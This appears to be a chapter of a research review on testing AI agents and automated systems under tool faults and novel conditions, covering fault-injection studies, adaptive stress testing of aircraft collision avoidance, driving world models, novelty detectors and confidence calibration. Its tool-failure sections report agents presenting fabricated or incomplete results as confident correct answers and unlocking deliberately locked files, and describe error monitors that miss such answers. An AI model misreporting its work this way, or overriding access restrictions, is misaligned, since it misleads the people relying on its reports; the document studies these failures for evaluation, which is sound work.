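Iannillo and colleagues wanted a mix of faults based on problems developers had reported. They collected discussions from 1,774 public projects that build tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads, of which about 14,800 described a failure. Two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand to check the classifications.

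The resulting mix was 71% error messages, 19% wrong or invalid data, and 10% delays and hangs. Ninety-one percent of the faults were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues call this a stress profile because people are more likely to write a bug report about a failure that keeps happening than about one that clears up in a second. The mix therefore doesn't estimate how often tools fail.

They then ran 25 tasks on two sizes of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model worked in three agent frameworks, the software that manages its planning and tool calls. Each combination ran three times with no injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. An AI judge scored how well the agent completed each task, from 0 to 10. The average was 8.08 with the inactive injector and 3.23 with faults.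 The ratio of the second score to the first is 0.40, far below the ratios near 1 that Rabanser and colleagues found.

Much of this difference comes from how the injector worked. It drew one fault at the agent's first tool call and, if the fault was permanent, applied it to every later call to any tool. Most agents therefore lost all their tools at the start. Of the 450 runs with the fault profile switched on, 55 had no fault, either because the agent called no tools or because the injector drew an intermittent fault that never appeared. The other 395 runs averaged 2.72.

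An agent without working tools often has no correct way to finish its task, and the best it can do is report the problem. The judge gave little credit for that. One agent explained that it couldn't reach the map search it needed and offered to try a different approach, and it scored zero on every measure. Another, denied access to a list of academic conferences, answered from memory and scored 9.4. A third did unit conversions itself, without calling the converter it had been given, and received 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 is therefore a much better measure of how much the agents depended on their tools than of how sensibly they behaved without them.

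Iannillo and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents tended to treat permanent faults as temporary. One agent spent four rounds guessing that it had formatted its request wrongly, even though the tool was permanently broken.

The framework seemed to matter. Agents in LangChain lost about 0.9 points less to the faults than agents in the other two frameworks. But the statistical evidence for this difference is weak, and agents in one of the other two frameworks made far more tool calls, so they encountered several times as many faults.

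### A wrong total that looks right

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, distinguished honest failures from false answers. They built 30 tasks around real files, small databases and a local web server, and gave each task a backup route to the answer. Their nine types of fault ranged from locked databases to replies with missing rows. Four models attempted the tasks, producing 2,100 runs with faults. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one.

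| Model | Correct | Confident false answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek recovered almost equally often, but Haiku gave more than three times as many false answers. A developer who compared only their success rates would miss the difference that matters most to anyone relying on the answers.

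One task asked for a company's total revenue. The injector returned only half the rows, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total "across all rows". The true figure was $48,750. The call had succeeded, the rows were genuine and the addition was correct, so checking the sum against the data the agent received would have found no error. A separate count of the rows would have shown that some were missing.

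Partial data produced the most false answers for every model. These are the combined results for some of the nine faults:

| Fault | Correct | Confident false answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Garbled output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| File or item not found | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |

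The 38% figure probably understates the danger, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was applied, for example when the reply already had only one row.

To check that the content of the reply was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues broke the same tool at the same point in another experiment and varied only what it returned. Misleading partial data led to false answers in 35% of runs, compared with 16% when the tool reported that the data were unavailable. The rates were 25% and zero for DeepSeek, and 37% and 33% for the smallest model, which often invented an answer even after the tool reported that it had no data.

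Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mistake silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it arrives and builds on it. When replies were partial or garbled, agents repeated the faulted call at most once in 91% of runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7% of runs, against 21% for those that retried once or never. However, the extra false answers in the second group may come from the type of fault, because a silent fault causes no visible failure and every run with partial data therefore falls into that group.

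### Attempts to catch the false answers

Kaynar and colleagues tried several remedies. The most elaborate combined a second, stronger model that watched for errors with a program that checked whether the numbers in the final answer appeared in the tools' output or could be derived from it. Across all faults, this raised correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut false ones from 17% to 11%. With partial data, false answers fell only from 38% to 32%. The monitor started only after an error message appeared, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. When it did check an answer from one of these runs, the numbers usually matched the incomplete rows.

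Telling the agents never to invent missing values reduced false answers to 14% overall, but didn't reduce them for partial data, because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing. Having the agents reason in writing before acting helped more broadly. Without this reasoning, false answers rose from 17% to 26%, although the share of correct answers stayed the same.

Agents can also repair some faults themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a locked file, DeepSeek's success rate with that fault rose from 10% to 82%, though the smallest model succeeded only 4% of the time. Unlocking a file is a good recovery if a technician locked it by mistake, but it may create a problem if the file was locked on purpose, as a payroll file might be.

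### Why the results differ

The three main experiments seem to disagree about whether agents can handle broken tools, but they made the agents deal with very different situations.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much broke | As little as 2% of calls | Usually every call | One chosen source per task |
| Usual fault | Loud and brief | Loud and permanent | A mix of nine types |
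| Way to finish | Try again | Often none | A second route |
| Effect of an honest "I couldn't" on the score | Counts as a failure | Usually a low score | Recorded separately |

Persistence and silence have had a direct test together. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a test of replanning called ToolMaze from 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. They ran every task without faults and then with each combination of loud or silent and transient or permanent. A silent fault might be a negative stock count, which has the right format but can't be true. Recovery could mean retrying, using another route, or giving up sensibly when there was none. On average, nine models recovered from this share of the faults after a warning that tools might fail:

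| | Fault clears after one call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud fault | 81% | 38% |
| Silent fault | 28% | 18% |

Agents recovered from most temporary faults, the main kind in Rabanser and colleagues' test, but from well under half of permanent faults, the main kind in Iannillo and colleagues' test. How long the faults lasted is therefore a good explanation for much of the gap between the two tests' results. Permanent faults seem to do less damage when agents can easily find another route. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents did about as well after a permanent "not found" error as after a timeout that would often clear on a retry.

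Kaynar and colleagues' experiment with different replies showed that many of the false answers occurred because tools failed silently. Silent failure can't account for most of the losses in Iannillo and colleagues' test, because most of its faults gave visible signs of failure. The test also left out partial and truncated replies, the fault that produced the most false answers elsewhere.

The choice of models also matters, since the four that Kaynar and colleagues tested ranged from 19% to 68% correct under the same faults. But it is unlikely to be the main reason for Rabanser and colleagues' high scores. Most of their 15 models scored near the maximum, even though the set included small, old ones such as Claude 3 Haiku.

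Individual cases, such as the zero for the honest agent without a map, show the effect of scoring, but nobody has rescored the same runs by all three methods. Kaynar and colleagues tested how far AI judges can be trusted. Two judges agreed on 67% of runs when sorting them by the agent's behaviour, and on 94% when comparing final answers with the truth. This favours their method over a general score for quality, at least for tasks with a known answer. Finding out how much each explanation contributes would require running the same agents through all three injectors and scoring every run the same way.

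### What a retry can repair

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) lets a developer reproduce a single fault and test a remedy for it. The program records a normal run, including every reply from the tools, then repeats the run with one reply altered. Everything else stays the same as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the agent fails, the developer adds a remedy and tests it against the same fault.

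Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faulty tools, ten for each of 12 types of fault. The agents passed 92% of scenarios with obvious faults, such as timeouts and refused access, but only 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with the year. Three agents presented the old figure as current, while the other two noticed the date and gave a recent estimate of about 1.43 billion.

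The weakest agent passed only three of the ten timeout scenarios, but it passed all ten when Mazumder and Lia added software that automatically repeated failed calls. With stale data, it passed three or four scenarios out of ten whatever remedy they tried. Retry software acts when it receives an error, and a reply with old census figures contains none. Catching the problem requires comparing the date in the reply with the question. The samples are small and Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale-data scenarios themselves, but the result fits Kaynar and colleagues' finding that error-based monitoring mostly misses partial data.

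A suitable warning may help with silent faults. Zhu and colleagues' figures in the table came from agents that were told that tools could fail and how to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of tasks with a transient silent fault when it had this advice and 7% when it didn't. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction had no such effect on partial data, perhaps because it told agents to be honest about missing data rather than to look for problems. The two studies also used different models and faults, so this comparison is only suggestive. A warning makes the fault less of a surprise, so an evaluator who wants to know how an agent behaves when it expects its tools to work should test it without one.

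Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* adds evidence that agents usually complete tasks despite brief, recoverable faults. It tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on everyday tasks such as booking flights and processing returns. Out of 80 runs per condition, agents completed 79 with timeouts only, 78 with partial replies, and 75 with limits on how often they could call a tool. With so few runs, the ranking of these faults could easily be due to chance. The high score with partial replies doesn't contradict Kaynar and colleagues, because Gupta's injector affected fewer than one call in five and the test checked the end result, such as whether the right booking existed. A truncated reply therefore lowered the score only if it changed that result.

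Gupta also compared two ways of running an agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Reflexion adds a step in which the agent criticises its own failed attempts. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that the extra reflection may make things worse, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to test an elaborate recovery method before trusting it.

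### Whether larger models tolerate faults better

The experiments' results differ partly because they measure different things. A larger model may complete more tasks with broken tools because it completes more tasks in general. It tolerates faults better only if it loses a smaller share of its normal performance than a smaller model does.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same Princeton group as Rabanser and colleagues, reports that robustness generally improves with model size. But its robustness score averages results for faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Most models already scored near the maximum on faults, so much of the improvement may come from handling reworded instructions better.

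Iannillo and colleagues directly measured the share of normal performance that each model kept under faults, and found no advantage for the larger model. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37. That is wide compared with the average share kept, about 0.40, so the larger model could have a large advantage or a large disadvantage. The two models also did about equally well without faults, and such easy tasks leave little room for size to help. With faults, the larger model reached the end of slightly fewer runs, 91% against 96%, but about half of that gap existed without faults.

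The two Llama models in Kaynar and colleagues' test came from the same family. The larger one gave more correct answers and fewer false ones, perhaps only because it was better at the tasks. Across the six open models that Zhu and colleagues compared, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an extra 17.9 percentage points of tasks completed without faults, but only 4.9 points more recoveries from faults. These models came from several companies and differed in much more than size, so the exact ratio between these gains deserves little weight.

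The evidence suggests that larger models usually get more done than smaller ones when tools fail, but it is unclear whether they lose a smaller share of their performance. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so quickly during 2026 that the failure rates reported here could already be out of date for the best models.

### Faults somebody thought of

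A broken tool may surprise the agent, but the person who programmed the fault injector chose the possible faults in advance. Kaynar and colleagues wrote nine types of fault, and Mazumder and Lia wrote twelve. An injector that chooses among these types at random still works within a closed world. Boult and colleagues argued that this is true of any program that generates novelties.

By using other people's bug reports, Iannillo and colleagues relied less on their own imagination to choose faults. But people only report faults they notice. If a tool drops half its rows and everyone believes the resulting total, nobody opens a discussion thread about it. A mix of faults based on reports therefore probably contains too few silent ones, and it misses the ones that go unnoticed longest.

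Several faults can also combine in a real failure, but Mazumder and Lia's program injects one fault at a time, and Zhu and colleagues left chains of failures for later work. In the hospital's 67-hour failure, an injector could have reproduced the broken network part, but not the modules that blocked the restart, because nobody remembered them.

Evaluators can test whether an agent's checks work on faults that its developers didn't prepare for. A developer might build a monitor using timeouts, refused access and missing rows, while a separate team tests it with stale prices, swapped columns and figures in the wrong currency. If the monitor catches only the first three, it recognizes only the faults it was built for. If it also catches most of the others, that is some evidence that it would catch faults neither team had thought of, though the test can't measure how often.

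## Simulations that search for failures

Unlike a fault injector, a search program can combine small, ordinary disturbances into long sequences that nobody specified in advance. People still build the simulator and decide which disturbances are possible, but the program finds combinations that make the system fail.

### The most probable way to fail

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most probable failure, because finding any failure at all is often too easy. A simulated oncoming car can always swerve into your lane too late for any driver to avoid it, but engineers learn more from a failure that is likely to happen.

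The method needs a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings. It also needs a definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping into the road. A learning program, the searcher, controls the disturbances:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation.
2. At each time step the searcher picks a disturbance and the system responds. The searcher's score changes by the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, which is negative, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
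3. If the run ends in failure, the searcher gets a large bonus. If it doesn't, the searcher loses points according to how far the run was from failure, for example the smallest gap between two cars.
4. The searcher uses the total to choose better disturbances in the next run.

The penalty in the third step lets the searcher tell a near miss from a wide one, so it can make progress before it has found a single failure. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation, the aim is to

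maximise Σ log p(x_t | s_t), subject to the run ending in failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two sequences of three steps both make the warehouse robot hit a forklift. In sequence A, the forklift slows down and turns towards the robot, and then a lamp fails. In sequence B, the forklift makes three moderately unusual moves.

| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Probability | Sum of logs |
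|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | −5.40 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The searcher prefers A, which is 4.5 times as probable, even though the failed lamp is the least likely step in either sequence.

Some simulators are too complicated for a search program to set every disturbance directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the program can instead choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. The same seeds always produce the same run, so engineers can replay any failure exactly.

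### Near-collisions in the air

The method's best-known early use was on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes as part of the validation team. They defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The searcher mainly controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

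The search started from 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react. The pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb, but was now below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. The starting positions were already dangerous and the search had 2,000 attempts at causing a failure from each one, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

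With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinated. Each pair exchanged messages about which aircraft would climb and which would descend. An aircraft that received contradictory messages normally stayed level while the others flew around it, but in these cases all three received contradictory messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design faults without being directed to them.

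Lee and colleagues also ran the older TCAS and the newer ACAS X side by side and searched for encounters that only one of them failed. They kept the ten best sequences from each of 2,700 starting positions. In 28 of these sequences, ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. When they reversed the search, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. These counts can't show how much safer ACAS X is, but in separate simulations of up to 75 million encounters, it cut the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018. Researchers still use the search method, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

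The ranking of failures is only as accurate as the probabilities people put into the simulator. In several simulated near-collisions, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. The simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues concluded that these cases were even rarer than their model predicted.

### From one failure to a failure rate

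The most probable failure may account for little of the total risk. If sequence A has a probability of 0.0045 but fifty other sequences like B also end in a collision, the fifty together are about eleven times as likely as A, so fixing only A leaves most of the collision risk.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing that drew on engineers in industry, describes a method called subset simulation. It estimates the total chance of a rare failure by breaking the failure into stages that are each more likely. Suppose one simulated drive in ten brings a car within five metres of another, one in ten of those brings it within one metre, and one in ten of those ends in a crash. The chance of a crash is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. At each stage the program makes small changes to the drives that got that far, so it doesn't waste runs on uneventful drives.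 The engineers said they already used similar techniques, but scenarios with many variables remained a serious obstacle.

It's also risky to test only the hardest cases. A bridge that holds the heaviest load will hold lighter ones, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that you generally can't assume the same of driving software. A car might stop correctly for a truck ten metres away, yet misjudge one thirty metres away and pull out in front of it.

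### A cheap stand-in for the system

Each run of a detailed simulation takes time, so testers often train a surrogate model, a faster substitute that predicts whether the real system would fail. Suppose the warehouse has 10,000 possible floor layouts and the robot fails on 100 of them. A tester who simulates 100 layouts at random should find about one failure. Suppose a surrogate flags 300 layouts and the robot fails on 60 of these. The surrogate's precision, the share of flagged layouts on which the robot fails, is 20%. Its recall, the share of all failures that it flags, is 60%. Simulating 100 of the flagged layouts should find about 20 failures.

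Bayesian optimisation chooses which simulation to run next. It uses a statistical model to predict the result for each untried layout and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. For example, one layout might have a predicted failure chance of 30% and resemble many that the tester has already tried, while another has a predicted chance of 20% and resembles none of them. The method may pick the second because its result would improve the model more.

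Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, combined a surrogate with a simpler selection rule, though they also call it Bayesian optimisation. Their method, IRTest, starts with a neural network trained on another agent's failures. In the main experiment, one test in five used a random scenario. For the rest, the program drew random scenarios until it found one with a predicted chance of failure above 50%. After every 5,000 tests, it retrained the network on the results so that its predictions better matched the behaviour of the agent under test.

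Yang and colleagues ran 150,000 tests in each of three simple simulated worlds, then checked the network's predictions on 200,000 separate tests. Average precision summarises the trade-off between precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators catch a prey | 0.081 → 0.156 | 6% → 25% | 56% → 24% |
| Three agents reach landmarks without colliding | 0.119 → 0.592 | 14% → 64% | 37% → 51% |
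| A two-legged walker crosses rough ground | 0.182 → 0.267 | 17% → 35% | 41% → 27% |

The tests became much more productive. In the first task, the share of flagged scenarios that ended in failure rose from about one in 17 to one in four. But in two of the three tasks, the network recognised a smaller share of the failures over time, because it concentrated on the kinds it already predicted well. When Yang and colleagues removed the random tests, that share fell to 4% in the walking task. They argue that random tests will eventually reach every failure, but this is also true of purely random testing, and it doesn't guarantee what a practical number of tests will find.

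When fewer tests could be run, the researchers kept three surrogates and adjusted only the weight each received. After 10,000 tests, average precision in the landmark task was 0.541, compared with 0.213 for retraining a single network. However, one of the three surrogates came from the agent being tested, and a tester with a new system wouldn't have such a surrogate. The initial surrogates also required data from 500,000 to 1 million runs. The study is good evidence that a surrogate can be corrected during testing, but it doesn't establish how many runs the method would save when testing something like a car.

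### Generated driving worlds

Traditional simulators contain objects that people modelled by hand. A generative world model instead learns from video to generate what happens next in a scene, including how the scene changes in response to a car's or robot's actions. The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo's version generates camera images and matching lidar data (distances measured with lasers).

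Engineers can control a scene by changing how the car drives, by rearranging the road and its users, or by describing what they want in words. Waymo has simulated a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. It can also replay a real drive to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

*WorldLens* (2025) describes how such a test runs. The driving system receives the generated video and steers, the simulator updates the car's position, and the world model generates the next frame from that position. The run ends when the car arrives, hits something or leaves the road.

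Waymo's account gives no figures comparing the results with real drives. Staging one flood also doesn't prepare a car for every flood. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road in April 2026, slowed down but still drove into it, which led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

### Whether the results hold on roads

The most direct evidence comes from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), in which the carmaker Xiaomi compared six versions of its driving software in a generated world and in real vehicles. For two faults, dangerous lane changes and braking too late, the versions ranked in the same order in both. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The minus sign presumably means that one test scored good driving and the other counted faults, though the paper doesn't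 explain it. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about −0.99 to −0.24, so the true agreement could be anywhere from rather weak to excellent. The paper gives these two faults as examples and doesn't report results for others.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, had more data, from a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They compared each real drive with its simulated copy on two measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and how well the car kept to the centre of its lane. Both correlations were above 0.9. This made simulated drives a useful supplement to real ones. With n matched pairs, k extra simulated drives and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated average falls by a fraction

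ρ² × k / (n + k).

At intersections, 138 matched pairs and 781 extra simulations estimated the average distance as precisely as 807 real drives would have. The same approach barely helped with a four-legged walking robot, whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Luo and colleagues caution that their method estimates averages and may miss the cases that matter most for safety.

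Experiments with robot arms suggest that simulators are better at ranking systems than at predicting how often each will fail. In *DREAM* (2026), three control programs ranked the same in a reconstructed scene as in reality, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but the simulated success rates were too low. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real ranking of eight programs, and the match improved with more trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, though every test began from the kind of position the simulator had trained on. A good ranking can help a developer choose between two versions, but deciding whether either is safe enough requires accurate failure rates. Even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee those, since simulated failure rates of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with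 real rates of 1%, 2% and 3%.

A generated world can also hide failures. O'Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, describes a test called WorldOracle in which a real robot arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed. A world model given the same starting scene and movements showed the gripper lifting the fruit. Seven leading models regularly made errors of this kind. O'Shei blames training on demonstrations, which mostly succeed. Most recorded drives similarly end without a crash, so Xiaomi added simulated collisions and other emergencies to its training data. Its comparison with real vehicles doesn't show whether this made the generated crashes more accurate.

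Realistic pictures are therefore a poor reason to trust a simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead recommends matched tests in simulation and reality. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says developers should also report rare events separately, because average city driving is a weak test. None of these comparisons includes matched tests of rare events on roads. Engineers can't produce a tornado for such a test, but they could flood a stretch of test track, generate the same scene in a simulator and check whether the car behaves alike in both.

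### Clean searches and missing events

When a search finds a failure, engineers can replay it and check whether the real system also fails. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which their search found no failure were safe or whether the search had missed something. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because it requires random trials and a searcher chooses its trials. A tester can add random tests, as IRTest does, and apply the rule to those alone, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulation.

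No search can find an event that its simulator can't produce. The ACAS X simulator gave every aircraft perfect sensors, so no search could have found a near-collision caused by a faulty reading. Worlds generated by video models can include far more events, but a person or program still has to request an unusual one, such as an elephant on the road. Adaptive stress testing would also need the probability of meeting an elephant, which a video model can't provide because its training data reflect how often people film elephants, and that has little to do with how often drivers meet them. Engineers can use a generated world to see how a car responds to an elephant, but they need records from real roads to decide whether to work on elephants or floods first.

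## Whether a system signals that it is out of its depth

Developers would have less need to simulate elephants if a driverless car could detect that the animal ahead was unlike anything it had encountered before. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might work. The car computes a confidence score for what it detects, and if the score falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm and slows down or stops. A medical program with low confidence in its reading of a scan would hand the scan to a doctor. Both responses depend on a warning signal, which engineers can get by measuring how much an input differs from the training data or by asking the system how confident it is.

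### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

In his talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes a program that identifies insects from streams to help biologists judge water quality. It learned 54 kinds of insect and named about 90% of specimens correctly. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and nets also bring up leaves and trash. The program could only give each of these one of its 54 names. By a rough estimate from 2011, a detector for new kinds, set so that its two error rates were equal, would have missed 20% of the new kinds and wrongly flagged 20% of the known ones. Dietterich considered the program unusable until someone solved this problem.

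A common type of detector works by distance:

1. A neural network that sorts images turns each one into a list of numbers, called features, just before it chooses a label.
2. The detector stores the features of the training images.
3. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the stored images with the closest features and averages the distances to them.
4. If the average is above a threshold, it raises an alarm. Engineers set the threshold with familiar images that the network didn't train on, for example so that 5% of them exceed it.

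Suppose the warehouse robot's network produces two features, and three stored floors have the values (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). A flooded floor has the values (5, 5). Its two nearest neighbours are both 5 away, so with a threshold of 1.5 the detector raises an alarm. A floor with forklift lines has the values (1, 1.5), only 0.5 from its two nearest neighbours, so the detector raises no alarm. Training never required the network to distinguish forklift lines from robot lines, so its features don't separate them.

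Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen new image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In an experiment that Dietterich reports, a network learned 80 classes of a standard photo collection, CIFAR-100, and was then shown images from the other 20. Two distance-based methods scored 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. A simpler method did best, at 0.72. It took the highest raw score the network gave to any known class and treated a low score as a warning.

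Dietterich explains that the network detects "the absence of familiarity" rather than novelty. A network that has never trained on elephants flags an elephant as unfamiliar because the animal's head activates few of the features it has learned. The trunk and tusks contribute nothing. A network trained on elephants would therefore mistakenly accept one with wings, because it ignores the wings, and a familiar object half hidden behind a crate can set off a false alarm.

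### What newer detectors can do

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested a distance-based score with no adjustable settings. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 0.81 for those trained on CIFAR-100. The large gap between these figures and 0.51 and 0.44 doesn't measure how far detectors have improved, because the unfamiliar images in this test came from other collections, which are usually easier to tell apart than new classes from the same collection.

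Lee and Kang also examined detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, one such detector scored 0.95 when the test images came from the same outside collection as its examples, but 0.75 when they came from a collection it had not been trained on, which was worse than the score with no settings at all. It had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. A developer who trains a detector on past unexpected inputs should therefore test it on unexpected inputs from a different source.

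Results on truly new classes vary widely. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, retrained document classifiers with one class left out each time, and a detector scored between 0.82 and 0.91 on the missing class. But when the missing class was online posts about Apple Mac hardware, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A program given labelled examples of those posts scored 0.88 at picking them out, so the features contained the difference, but the detectors had no way to identify which difference mattered.

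A faulty test can also make a good detector look bad. Balachandran first measured a score of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the network had trained on the supposedly new class and the detector correctly classified it as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without that class, the same detector scored 0.911.

Dietterich expected networks trained on very broad data to have better features for spotting novelty, but broad training doesn't help everywhere. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), three detectors built on CLIP, a general model of images and text, generally did worse than specialised detectors on industrial photographs of almonds.

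### How many false alarms people can handle

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a robot has to run with one. Suppose each of the warehouse's forty robots checks 1,000 scenes in an eight-hour shift, and two of those scenes are new. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar scenes produces about 50 false alarms per robot. Even if the detector catches both new scenes, 50 of its 52 alarms are false, and the two supervisors together get about 260 calls an hour. They will soon approve everything without looking. Waymo's driverless cars have overloaded their help line with requests.

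A stricter threshold that flags only 0.1% of familiar scenes cuts the false calls to five an hour, but the robots will miss more of the new scenes, and the AUROC doesn't measure how many more. A warehouse manager needs to know what share of new scenes the detector catches when the number of false alarms is one the supervisors can handle.

### Asking the system how confident it is

An agent based on a language model can state its confidence in words. The usefulness of that statement depends on the agent's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails.

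Two hypothetical agents each complete seven tasks out of ten. Agent A reports 70% confidence on every task, while Agent B reports 90% on each task it completes and 80% on each one it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One minus the Brier score | 0.79 | 0.80 |

To score calibration, an evaluator groups the tasks by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. Agent A has no gap. Agent B's stated confidence is 10 points too low on its seven successes and 80 points too high on its three failures, so its average gap is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31. It is overconfident overall, with an average stated confidence of 87% and a success rate of 70%. Discrimination is another AUROC, the chance that a success has a higher stated confidence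 than a failure, with ties counting as half.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It combines both properties, and here two very different agents get almost the same score. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability, though they also report the other two.

Suppose stopping to ask costs $50 and a failure costs $200, so an agent should ask when its chance of failure is above 25%. Agent A always reports a 30% chance of failure, so it asks on all ten tasks, which costs $500. Agent B never reports more than 20%, so it never asks, and its three failures cost $600. An engineer who has checked Agent B's record can tell it to ask whenever it reports more than a 15% chance of failure. It then asks on only the three tasks it would have failed, which costs $150. No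 threshold can help Agent A in this way, because it reports the same chance of failure for every task. Engineers can use past results to correct poor calibration, as long as the pattern holds, but they can't separate likely failures from likely successes if the agent gives the same answer for both.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones, with Claude models doing especially well. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks but not on GAIA's more open-ended questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Part of the gain in calibration could come from higher accuracy. A model that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated when its success rate rises from 60% to 90%, even if it is no better at recognizing its own limits.

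Calibration was among the scores that improved most when Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, because wrong answer keys had made correct agents look overconfident. The researchers asked each agent for its confidence only after it had finished. That can help a person decide whether to check the work, but it comes too late to prevent a payment or deletion the agent has already made.

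### Questions with no right answer

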